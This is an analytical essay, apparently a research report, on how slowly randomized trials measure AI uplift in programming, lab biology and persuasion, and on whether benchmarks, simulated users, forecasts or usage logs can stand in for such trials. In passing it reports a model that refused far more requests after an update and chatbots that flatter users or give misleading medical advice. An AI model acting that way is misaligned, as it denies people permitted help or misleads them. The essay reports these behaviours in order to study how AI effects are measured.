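Most slow trials eventually give an answer, even if it comes too late to be useful. Productivity trials also get harder to run the longer researchers wait, because participants give up more by working without AI as it improves. At $50 an hour, METR would pay $100 for a task that takes two hours with AI and $1,000 for the same task if it takes 20 hours without it. The extra pay doesn't help much if the developer hates the extra hours or has an employer waiting for the work.

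People who have AI also take on projects they would never have attempted by hand, and those projects have no realistic control condition. Researchers can ask how long the work would have taken without AI, but perhaps nobody would have done it.

Control groups are easier to arrange in trials of misuse and persuasion. A novice who doesn't grow cells for a living can do without a chatbot for eight weeks, and a control group in a persuasion trial only has to talk about something else. For ordinary programming, the best time to measure the difference between AI and no AI has probably passed. An AI developer that needs this baseline in 2028 can't get it by commissioning a bigger trial then, unless it pays programmers enough to go back to working without AI.

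Medical researchers handle a similar situation by comparing a new drug with the current standard treatment rather than with nothing. The equivalent here is to compare two AI models.

### Measuring one model against another

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. The program fine-tunes a language model, which means it trains an existing model further. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

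Because the task is fixed, nobody can hold back the jobs where AI helps most, and nobody has to work without AI. But the task suits agents unusually well because its score, a program's running time, is automated. The result also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's threshold, which is relative to progress without much help from AI. If three new generations each gave a speed-up of 1.8, work would be 5.8 times as fast as with the first model. To convert that into a speed-up over no AI, researchers would need a reliable figure for the first model, which the follow-up trial did not provide, and would have to assume that speed-ups from different tasks multiply.

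On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order cut off Claude Fable 5, and for about two and a half weeks developers who had used it went back to older models, mostly Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard used the shutdown to compare the models in a natural experiment, in which outside events rather than researchers determined which model developers used. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that the amount of code projects accepted from these developers barely changed. Starting to use a coding agent at all made far more difference than which model it ran on.

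This doesn't contradict METR's pilot, because a faster developer may still have to wait for a colleague to review the code, and a count of accepted changes doesn't show whether they became more valuable. But this is a reason not to assume that working 1.8 times as fast on one scored task produces 1.8 times as much finished work.

METR is also considering shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, so that fewer people refuse or break the rules. These would probably give cleaner data, but a trial lasting a few days can't show whether code written quickly causes problems months later. Another option is to assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Participants could no longer withhold particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise.

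### Estimates without a control group

Researchers can do without a control group by estimating how long finished work would have taken without AI. Epoch AI had language models estimate this for software engineers' output, and METR examined 5,305 records of its own technical staff working with Claude Code, a coding agent. Both treat the result as an upper bound on the gain. If AI lets a researcher build a data display in one hour instead of 20, the speed-up is 20-fold, but the researcher has gained much less than 19 hours if the display is only slightly useful. For this reason, METR separates uplift on the tasks people did before AI, uplift on the tasks they choose with it, and uplift in the value of their work.

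In its 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, METR asked separately how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while the medians for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the mistaken estimates in the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Researchers also examined seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. Two of the seven had public work that the researchers could check, and the researchers were confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may have been overrepresented.

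Surveys may still be useful for tracking change if people's errors stay about the same. On one question, respondents put the gain from AI at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026. But METR's first trial, which was under way in March 2025 with different people, measured a slowdown, so even the direction of a survey result needs checking against other evidence.

Usage records don't depend on anyone's opinion. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI research that AI performs, but this share doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If AI instantly did 26% of the work and people took as long as before on the rest, the whole job would go $1/0.74$, or about 1.35, times as fast. If that 26% consisted of extra tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, the original job would go no faster.

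Task tests need no users, but they are getting harder to build, as the title of a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), suggests. To test judgement, METR asked models to design new evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's employees considered none of the evaluations useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that scored highest on Epoch's capabilities index. Tests like these can reveal weaknesses that benchmarks miss, but experts have to judge the answers, and the results measure the model rather than how much faster people work with it.

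The fixed-task trial seems the most promising of these methods for comparing new models, but evaluators often have time only for quick tests before a release. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5's effect on AI research, and used five tasks.

### The same number for sales and for safety

AI companies also want to know how much their products speed up work, because customers pay for that speed-up. A company deciding whether to buy thousands of subscriptions has the same question as a safety team and faces the same problems: people withhold tasks from the trial and misjudge how much AI helps them. On this question, safety work doesn't depend on slow trials more than capabilities work does, because neither has a good quick measure of AI's effect on real work.

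Capabilities work can continue without knowing whether AI speeds up real work, since developers can learn from their customers after a release. But someone has to estimate the acceleration to apply a safety threshold for accelerated research, and a wrong estimate could leave a company without the safeguards it had planned. Safety decisions therefore still depend more on slow trials, because capabilities developers can do more while uncertain, not because their experiments are faster.

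Commercial demand should at least help pay for trials. It also creates a conflict of interest, because a large speed-up is good for sales but can bring expensive obligations under a safety policy. At Anthropic's threshold, these include ambitious security research and detailed logs of all critical AI development. There is no sign that Anthropic lowered its estimates to avoid these obligations, and it gave METR unusual access. But it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. Commercial value can therefore lead a company to obtain evidence sooner but withhold it from regulators and the public.

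A company could run its own trial, but a control group without AI would lose a lot of work. Cotra reports that Anthropic staff informally estimate that internal models speed them up about twelvefold. If they are roughly right, a researcher who worked without AI for a month would lose about eleven twelfths of that month's output. Chan, Padarath and colleagues accordingly rate trials as taking much more effort than staff surveys. Comparing each new model with the previous one would sacrifice far less work. With a design like METR's, each participant would give up one working day. The company already has the researchers, the models and a commercial reason to want the result.

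## How long a trial takes and whether automation widens the lag

The time participants spend on a trial is only part of the wait for results. Researchers also have to design the tasks, get ethics approval, recruit people, analyse the data and publish. AI may speed up that work far more than it speeds up a novice's practice in a laboratory, so the effect of automation on the evidence lag depends on how much of the total time is practice.

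### Where the time goes

The laboratory work in Active Site's trial took eight weeks, at most about 15% of a project that occupied four people for more than a year. Before the first session, the team had to design and pilot the tasks, secure ethics approval and recruit 153 people, according to Luca Righetti's account on METR's website. Hong and colleagues published the results on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session. Four new leading models came out while the team was running the trial.

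| Stage | In Active Site's trial | What could shorten it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and piloting | Five new laboratory tasks | Reusing the tasks; AI agents in pilot tests | Checking the difficulty with real novices |
| Ethics approval | An ethics board and a biosafety committee | One approval that covers later models | Review of new hazards |
| Recruitment | 153 people from the Boston area | A pool of people who have already passed screening | Finding new novices |
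| Time with participants | Eight weeks | Longer days and more laboratory space | Learning, and the growth of cells |
| Analysis | Statistics and chat transcripts | AI that writes code and reads transcripts | Checking the AI's work |
| Publication | A paper, after an advisory board agreed | Early private reports | Deciding what is safe to publish |

Piloting is hard to hand over to AI. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested using AI agents as extra participants in pilot studies, where they could quickly find badly designed tasks or loopholes in the scoring. But an agent can't reveal how often a beginner will contaminate a dish of cells. Even with pilot tests and expert advisers, Active Site misjudged how hard the tasks would be. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots or more time for participants, either of which would lengthen the next trial.

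Paskov and colleagues found the same conflict between speed and rigour across the 16 studies that their interviewees discussed. A thorough study of a long task can take months or years, and the model and even the research question may change before it ends. Stricter statistics add to the work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers claim a new effect only if chance alone would produce such a large difference less than 0.5% of the time, instead of the usual 5%. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, this multiplies the number of participants by

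$$\left(\frac{2.81+0.84}{1.96+0.84}\right)^2\approx 1.7$$

where 1.96 and 2.81 are the usual and stricter cut-offs, in standard errors, and 0.84 provides the 80% chance. The additional participants can work at the same time as the rest, so they mostly cost money and laboratory space rather than weeks.

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Righetti compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for a leading virology benchmark and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Money was not the main obstacle. Righetti considers good staff harder to find, especially people who can run the operation from day to day. The trial also needed people for work that software can schedule but can't yet do. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes trained safety officers who watched the participants continuously. Two couriers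 carried samples to the assessors so that no assessor would know who had used AI.

More money could have taken only some weeks off the eight-week trial. The 156 hours of sessions would fit into about four weeks of eight-hour days. Active Site ran separate morning and afternoon sessions to share its laboratory space, so full days for everyone would have needed more room. But to pass the cell-growing task, participants had to keep cells alive through three rounds of growth and transfer, and longer working days would not make the cells divide faster. Novices might also learn less if the same hours were packed into half as many weeks.

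AI could probably save more time on analysis. Righetti gives the example of finding bad advice in hundreds of pages of chat transcripts, which a model can read in minutes, although a person should check some of what it finds. Publication adds a separate delay, and some results are never published. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues' interviewees discussed, nine were public and four were under review. The researchers didn't expect to publish the other three because of commercial secrecy or security. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* describes a University of Oxford study which found that people using AI often got wrong health advice. The study tested GPT-4o and two other models, but OpenAI had moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.2 by the time journalists were discussing the result.

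### Experiments that AI already runs

AI agents now do almost all the work of running some psychology experiments, though the participants are still people. In *AUTO-PSYCH*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) had agents study which sequences of coin flips people find more random. The agents started with four theories from the psychology literature, each written as a short program. They picked pairs of sequences on which the theories disagreed, built a web page to display them, and recruited 40 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. They then used the answers to write better theories and repeated the process. Data collection took 25 to 48 minutes for each of nine experiments. All nine ran under one ethics approval from Stanford University, with a fixed template and a consent form that the software added automatically.

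*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) reports on a similar system used in ten online studies of how 250 people chose between products that experts had rated. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system that went from hypothesis to finished paper in about 17 hours of processing, at $114 per project. Paying the 288 participants cost about $4,500. People still obtained the ethics approval and launched the study.

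None of these systems measured uplift or persuasion, but a persuasion trial that collects opinion ratings immediately has much the same form as the experiments they ran. Premise 3 is therefore mostly wrong about short on-screen tasks, where an automated system could plausibly produce a result the same day. An ethics board would probably give more scrutiny to agents that invent ways to manipulate people than to agents that ask about coin flips. Automation also can't shorten follow-up periods, such as the ten-month follow-up on people's political opinions.

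### When the lag grows

The lag in release intervals, $L$, is the trial's total time $T$ divided by the release interval $R$:

$$L=\frac{T}{R}$$

To see what automation does to $T$, researchers can borrow Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. If AI makes a share $p$ of the trial $s$ times as fast, the whole trial becomes faster by a factor of

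$$S=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

A hypothetical trial takes 20 months: 12 for preparation, two with participants, and six for analysis and publication. If a new model is released every four months, the results arrive five models late. If AI makes everything except the participants' time ten times as fast, the share of the trial that speeds up, $p$, is 18/20, or 0.9. The whole trial then runs $1/(0.1+0.09)$, or about 5.3, times as fast and takes 3.8 months.

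| Scenario | Trial time | Release interval | Lag in release intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 20 months | 4 months | 5 |
| Faster trial, releases twice as fast | 3.8 months | 2 months | 1.9 |
| Faster trial, releases ten times as fast | 3.8 months | 0.4 months | 9.5 |

If releases come $r$ times as fast, the new lag is $L\times r/S$, so the lag grows only if $r$ is larger than $S$, which is about 5.3 in this example. Even if AI did all the other work instantly, the two months with participants would remain, so $S$ cannot exceed $1/(1-p)$, which is ten here. If releases sped up by more than that, the lag would grow even with the rest of the trial fully automated.

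Premise 3 alone doesn't imply a growing lag, because Amdahl's law also applies to capabilities work, where the slow part is training and experiments rather than people. Forethought interviewed AI company employees, who guessed that a huge increase in AI labour would speed up progress 2 to 20 times. The break-even point in the example, 5.3 times, is within that range, so the same automation could plausibly shrink or widen the lag.

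Measured in release intervals, the tested model can get further out of date even as the full lag shrinks. Researchers don't have to choose a model until the participants start, so the 12 months of preparation delay the answer without making the model older. In the example, the answer originally concerns a model from eight months earlier, or two release intervals. Automation cuts the eight months to 2.6, a speedup of only about 3.1 times. If releases came four times as fast, the full lag would fall from 5 to 3.8 release intervals, but the tested model would be 2.6 intervals old instead of two.

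So far, releases have sped up much less than this. Epoch AI lists the models from any company that set a new record on its capabilities index. A new record came every 65 days on average from September 2024 to October 2025, and every 41 days from then until June 2026. Five models set records between Active Site's first session and the publication of its results. A new record doesn't always mean a clearly stronger model, since GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by only 0.3 points. The record score rose by about 13 points a year in the first period and 18 in the second, which is 1.4 times as fast, while records came 1.6 times as often. To keep the lag steady, a trial team would have to speed up by about as much, which better organisation might achieve without any AI.

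### A hospital trial that took 98 days

The best precedent for speeding up trials through organisation is RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for people in hospital with Covid-19. Its two chief investigators drafted the protocol on 10 March 2020 and announced the results for the steroid dexamethasone 98 days later, after enrolling more than 11,000 patients, The BMJ reports. They wrote the protocol in two days by adapting one from a 1988 trial, according to the James Lind Library. The first patient joined nine days after they wrote it. Their colleague Haynes told The Biomedical Scientist that most trials normally take a year or 18 months to get that far. By that estimate, RECOVERY finished its set-up roughly 40 to 60 times faster than usual, without AI.

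Landray (2020) lists the trial's main outcome as death within 28 days, so the doctors had to wait 28 days for each patient's result and could not shorten that part of the trial. Set-up, enrolment and analysis added only ten weeks.

RECOVERY was an *adaptive trial*, in which researchers change the study as results come in. According to Wellcome, RECOVERY's researchers dropped treatments that didn't work and added new ones. It was also a *platform trial*, in which several treatments share one control group and one set of procedures, so a new drug doesn't need a new trial. RECOVERY began with four treatment groups and a control group twice the size of each. With $n$ patients in each treatment group, it would need $6n$ patients, while four separate trials with equal groups would need $8n$.

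An AI version would keep a laboratory open, with the same tasks and an internet-only group, and add each new model as another treatment. Righetti notes that most of the costs are fixed, so adding a model is fairly easy once the participants are there, although each model still needs enough people for a useful comparison.

This laboratory would be harder to run than RECOVERY in some ways. RECOVERY's patients were already in 176 hospitals, and the health service kept records of who survived. An AI trial has to find its novices, give them somewhere to work and supervise them for weeks. Its control group would also go out of date. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that the same group of people would be more familiar with AI after six months. If researchers compared this year's AI users with last year's internet users, they could not separate the effect of a better model from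 changes in people and in the internet, so they would have to keep recruiting for both groups.

### Starting the next trial sooner

Active Site's next trial should need less preparation than its first because it can reuse the tasks and scoring rules. A standing pool of people who have already passed screening and safety training would also shorten recruitment. Prolific maintains such a pool for online studies, so agents could recruit 40 people and collect their answers in under an hour. But people are no longer novices after eight weeks of practice, so a laboratory can use each one only once and its staff would have to keep refilling the pool.

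Ethics boards could approve a protocol once and let researchers change the model without a new review. That seems reasonable as long as the tasks and materials stay the same, because a newer chatbot doesn't make the lab's cells more dangerous. A trial with riskier materials, or one that tests experts on new research, should still get its own review.

Righetti proposes a trial about every six months, or a continuous one if decision-makers need constant evidence. On the optimistic assumption that each trial takes three months from the choice of models to the answer, a six-month schedule would mean that the latest evidence concerned models that were three months old when the results arrived and nine months old just before the next results. If a new record comes every 41 days, those models would be between two and seven records behind.

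Continuous enrolment would shorten the wait between trials, but the eight weeks of practice alone take longer than 41 days. A laboratory of Active Site's size could also enrol only about 110 people for each record-setting model, and even 153 were too few to reliably detect a doubling of the success rate. The laboratory would have to skip some models or treat several as a single treatment that changes during the trial.

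Model snapshots can prevent an update from ruining a trial, though they don't make the trial shorter. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues about a model that began to refuse far more requests after an update, with no way to get the old version back. If an update reaches only some participants in the AI group, they are no longer all testing the same model. If it reaches all of them at the same time, the comparison with the control group still works, but the result applies to a changing product. A snapshot avoids both problems if the developer keeps it available, but participants then use an ageing model until the trial ends. The developer could partly offset this by giving researchers the snapshot before release.

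Phased releases could produce evidence while recruiting hardly any participants. Companies often give a new product to some users before others, and if server capacity or geography determines who gets it first, researchers can compare the two groups as a natural experiment. This could work well for studying productivity, which companies can partly track in ordinary use. It wouldn't work for studying biological weapons risk, because almost no users try to make such weapons and the comparison can only begin after the company has released the model to some users.

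The easiest way to save time may be to tell decision-makers a trial's result before the paper is ready. Britain's health service recommended dexamethasone within four hours of RECOVERY's announcement, according to the University of Oxford. Active Site also shared information before publication. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* says that Active Site got in touch about the trial in August 2025, six months before the paper came out. Once forecasters knew the results and one another's predictions, their estimates of biological risk moved much closer together.

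Developers could get private reports in the same way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for Active Site's trial and had a representative on its advisory board, so there was already a channel to them. Companies might then act on figures that outsiders can't check or that later change. Hong and colleagues, for example, lowered the standard for success in the virus task after the last session, but before they knew which participants had used AI. A private report should therefore wait until the researchers have settled such choices, but not until the paper is finished.

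At present the longest delay is between one trial and the next. Active Site has committed to repeating its study, but by early December 2026 more than 15 months had passed since the study's last session, apparently without a newer trial. The eight weeks participants need can explain only a small part of that gap.

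## Whether quicker measures can stand in for a trial

Long gaps between trials would matter much less if a quicker measurement could predict the next trial's result. Medical researchers have the same problem, because a drug's effect on survival can take years to appear. They sometimes use a *surrogate endpoint*, a quick measurement such as blood pressure or tumour size that they expect to predict the outcome that matters. Premise 4 amounts to the claim that no surrogate is good enough to replace AI trials.

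### A surrogate that failed

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard for surrogates. *Informed decision‐making* quotes his definition, which requires that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. If blood pressure met this standard as a surrogate for strokes, a drug could prevent strokes only by lowering blood pressure, and once doctors knew a patient's blood pressure, knowing whether the patient took the drug would tell them nothing more about the risk. Most drugs have more than one effect, so few surrogates meet the standard. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as important in concept but of limited use in practice.

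The best-known failure of a quicker measure involved heart drugs. After a heart attack, some people have many extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and these people are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats. The *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) tested whether suppressing them saved lives. It enrolled only patients whose extra beats a drug could suppress, so judged by extra beats alone, treatment worked for everyone in the trial.

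After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991). Most of the extra deaths came from abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

The extra beats did show which patients were in danger, but those patients were still in danger after the beats were removed. Cancer researchers have found a less dramatic version of the same pattern. According to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, proposed surrogates usually predict which patients will do well, but less often predict which treatments will help.

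The equivalent mistake with AI would be to conclude that a higher benchmark score always means more uplift because models with higher scores tend to be more useful. A benchmark is a good stand-in only if changes in its score predict changes in what people achieve. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) works out when companies can change an AI product without first testing the change on users. It proves that a measure can meet Prentice's standard within every experiment and still give no information about which changes will help. Companies have to check, across many past changes, whether the ones that raised the quick score also improved what users did.

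Schultzberg tried this on 183 experiments with news headlines. An AI model rated how clearly each headline described its article, and the change in that rating served as the quick measure. It explained only about 2% of the variation in how much a new headline changed the click rate, although both were measured fairly precisely. An editor could not have approved a headline on its rating alone, because that would have required an improvement of 134 points on a 100-point scale. The poor result is unsurprising, since a clearer headline isn't necessarily more appealing.

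Even a very good substitute for a trial can't settle many decisions. In an example with invented numbers, Schultzberg supposes that a quick score accounts for 60% of the variation in real effects. A company willing to be wrong 10% of the time could decide only about a fifth of its changes using the score and would have to test the rest on users. Most of the changes in the example have small effects, so they are hard to judge from the score. A new generation of models may be a bigger change and therefore easier to judge, but few people would accept a 10% chance of error about biological weapons.

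### Benchmarks

A low benchmark score can help rule out a risk even if the benchmark can't generally replace a trial, because a model without expert knowledge can't give expert advice. But a high score can't confirm the risk, because a novice using the model still has to ask the right question, recognise a good answer and carry it out by hand.

A low score was never conclusive. A model that scored below virologists could still score far above undergraduates, which might be enough for an easier task. Testers could also have failed to elicit the model's best performance. But human experts' scores gave developers a clear threshold, and a model below it was probably not a substitute for an expert.

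Once models beat the experts, developers could no longer use the experts' score as a dividing line. Harder questions would again separate one model from the next, but nobody knows which score on them would correspond to dangerous help. Luca Righetti points out in a post on METR's website that this also makes benchmarks less cost-effective. Developers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, which spreads out its cost. But if much of its value was in showing that models did worse than experts, and models overtake the experts within months, its cost per useful year is closer to that of a trial.

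A low score offers less reassurance about harms to users, because a chatbot can flatter someone or encourage an unhealthy attachment without knowing any virology. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) argues that capability is a poor proxy for effects on people, because models with similar scores can differ in how they behave and how they affect users. The two versions of GPT-4o in the persuasion trials show how much similar models can differ.

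Many benchmarks also use an AI model to mark the answers, which can introduce an error. Schultzberg gives the example of a judge that correctly passes 90% of an old model's good answers but only 87% of a new model's, perhaps because it prefers a certain style. A real improvement of two percentage points then looks like a loss of a quarter of a point. Asking ten times as many questions would make the estimate more precise without removing this error.

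### Simulated people

If a quicker measure lacks a human participant, a developer could have another AI model simulate one. A simulated user costs almost nothing, never drops out and can finish a conversation in seconds.

The Oxford study by Bean, Payne and colleagues was a preregistered randomized trial of how members of the public use GPT-4o and two other models to make medical decisions. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that participants often gave the chatbot incomplete or incorrect information, and that the chatbot sometimes gave misleading information. According to Nature Asia (2026), they concluded that neither existing benchmarks nor simulated conversations predict these problems. A chatbot that diagnoses well from a complete list of symptoms can still fail when a patient leaves out an important one.

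A larger comparison suggests why simulated users miss this. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 AI models playing the same customers, who needed help with a flight or an online order, on 165 tasks. The customer service agent, which always ran on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. The table compares the customers played by people with those played by GPT-4o.

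| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Very short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Trying a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The simulated customers also tended to volunteer names, order numbers and dates at the start, so the agent rarely had to work out what was missing. More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues told one model how real customers differed from simulated ones, some of its behavior became more human-like, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

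*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study of people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on the hardest ones. Simulated users that overrated every agent by the same amount could still be used to compare two agents. But because the error varies with difficulty, an update that helped mainly with hard tasks could look less useful than it was. The simulated users were also worst at standing in for speakers of Indian English and African American English.

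Simulation works better in survey experiments, in which people read something and answer questions. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, a study led by Ashwini Ashokkumar of Harvard, covers 70 such experiments with 119,330 American participants. The researchers had GPT-4 answer as a representative sample of Americans and compared its answers between the experimental groups. The simulated effects were systematically too large, but they correlated strongly with the real ones. This held even for studies unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the correlation wasn't simply due to memorized results. The correlations were lower in a second set of 15 very large experiments, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

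Other results are less encouraging. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to validate simulated participants. In the largest replication it describes, from 2025, AI models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects in 156 published studies. They also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If one model produced both figures, it found significant effects about as often when the human study had not as when it had, so a significant simulated result would be almost no evidence of what a human study would find. Some of the human studies may have missed small real effects, but probably most did not.

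Researchers also can't easily hide an experiment from a simulated participant. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) explains that if they hide the design, the model may not notice what they are testing, but if they reveal it, the model may respond to the design instead of behaving as a person would.

Researchers can correct for these errors by combining many simulated participants with a smaller number of real ones. Suppose they simulate $N$ people and also recruit $n$ real people, for each of whom they have both the real answer $Y_i$ and the simulated answer $\hat{Y}_i$. A corrected estimate of the average is

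$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat{Y}_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i-\hat{Y}_i\right)$$

For example, if 60% of 10,000 simulated people sign a petition, and a check against 200 real people shows that the simulation overstates signing by eight percentage points, the corrected figure is 52%. Hullman and colleagues favour this kind of calibration because it removes the simulation's bias under assumptions that researchers can state and defend. They consider uncorrected simulations suitable for exploring ideas and choosing which human experiment to run.

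Calibration makes a trial cheaper but not necessarily shorter. In a laboratory trial, even a small group of real participants would need the full eight weeks of practice.

### Forecasts

Researchers can also ask people to predict a trial's result. During the Active Site trial, the Forecasting Research Institute began a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table shows their median predictions for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

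| | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The people who knew the most about laboratory work made the worst predictions, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for beginners. The superforecasters' prediction for the internet group was close, but they expected three times as many successes with AI as there were. The forecasts look better in relative terms, because the superforecasters expected AI to double a novice's chances and the trial was too small to rule that out.

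Overestimating effects seems to be common. *Forecasting Social Science* analyses 53,298 predictions about 100 research projects, 66 of which have results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, though their average prediction was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. GPT-4 also overestimated effects in Ashokkumar's study. If the overestimate is consistent, researchers can scale predictions down, but they need results from similar trials to know by how much. For laboratory uplift, they have one large trial and a pilot with ten people.

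AI forecasters now come close to professional forecasters on general questions. They could predict results for every new model within minutes, which no panel of virologists would do. But matching the professionals wouldn't be enough, since the superforecasters' predictions for the AI group were also far off. An AI forecaster has no more laboratory trials to learn from than the superforecasters did. It would probably do better on persuasion, where researchers have published many experiments with the same design.

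The forecasts also help show how much a trial is worth. Before seeing the results, the median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who answered again afterwards, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. The median rose to 0.7% when forecasters were asked to imagine a new trial in which AI made success five times as likely. They evidently thought that such a trial measures something relevant, but that much else determines whether an outbreak happens.

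The forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. They assumed slow progress, whereas the biosecurity researchers who reviewed the models' advice expect newer models to help more. A repeat trial would show which group to trust between trials.

### Records of real use

Developers already have a large number of conversation records, which can show how people phrase requests, where they get stuck and which features they ignore. In the Active Site trial, for example, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model find the problem. An automated test that always supplied the photograph would not have shown this.

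Records are much weaker evidence of what the model caused. If heavy users of a companion chatbot are lonelier than other people, the chatbot may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have been more likely to use it. Records also don't show what happens after a conversation ends, so a developer can see that someone asked how to grow cells but not whether the cells grew.

Rare misuse is harder still to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of a model's 100 million users are trying to make a biological weapon, and that a classifier flags nine of them along with one in 10,000 of the other users. Reviewers would have to read about 10,000 false alarms to find the nine real cases, and many of the false alarms would come from students and scientists asking similar questions for good reasons. A careful attacker could also spread the questions over several accounts, or run a model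 with downloadable weights on a private computer, where the developer has no records.

Even if a developer found the attackers, it would not know how much the model helps them. If it identified five serious attempts and knew that all had failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% level of confidence. The developer also wouldn't know how the attackers would have done without the model. Although records are a good way to discover misuse that needs stopping, they are poor evidence that there is little of it.

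### Checking benchmarks with regular trials

Under Righetti's proposal, developers would keep using benchmarks for each new model, and trials every six months would check whether people were still interpreting the benchmark results correctly. The proposal covers only releases that a developer can at least partly reverse, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model it hosts. It wouldn't protect anyone from a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

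Properly checking whether a quicker measure can stand in for a trial would take many trials. At that pace, six comparisons between models would take about three years. With only six, two unrelated measures would have a correlation stronger than 0.81, positive or negative, about one time in 20, so any weaker correlation would be inconclusive.

Random error in the trials makes the relationship look weaker than it is. If $r^2$ is the share of the variation in true uplift that the benchmark accounts for, Schultzberg shows that researchers who ignore the errors will find, on average over many comparisons, only

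$$r^2_{\text{observed}}=\kappa_B\,\kappa_U\,r^2$$

where $\kappa_B$ and $\kappa_U$ are the shares of the variation in measured benchmark scores and measured uplift that reflect real differences rather than chance. In the Active Site trial, chance alone would typically move the difference between the groups by almost four percentage points. If true uplift also varied by about four points from model to model, $\kappa_U$ would be roughly a half, and a perfect benchmark would appear to explain only half of the variation.

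Schultzberg's method corrects for this but needs a lot of data. In simulations with an error target of 5%, a decision rule based on 100 past comparisons missed the target 20% of the time, compared with 13% for 200 comparisons and 6% for 400. Software companies can accumulate hundreds of product tests, but researchers running two trials a year with one comparison each would need 50 years to reach 100 comparisons.

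Researchers who run laboratory trials could check a benchmark against them faster by testing several models in each trial, as Righetti suggests, or by comparing success at individual laboratory steps. But a chance result in a shared control group affects every model's comparison, and the same person's results at different steps aren't independent, so these comparisons provide less evidence than the same number of separate trials. Persuasion researchers have already tested 19 models in a single set of experiments. They could check a benchmark properly within a year or two, but they need one much less because their trials take only days.

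A single trial can be useful even if it doesn't establish a general relationship between benchmark scores and uplift. If the models in a trial gave novices little help, a later model of the same type with lower benchmark scores probably gives little help too. Developers of smaller models can therefore use the trial models' scores as a threshold instead of the experts' score. This doesn't help with the newest leading models, which score higher than any model researchers have tested in a trial. A finding of large uplift would apply to new models for longer, because a stronger successor is unlikely to be less helpful unless its developer adds safeguards.

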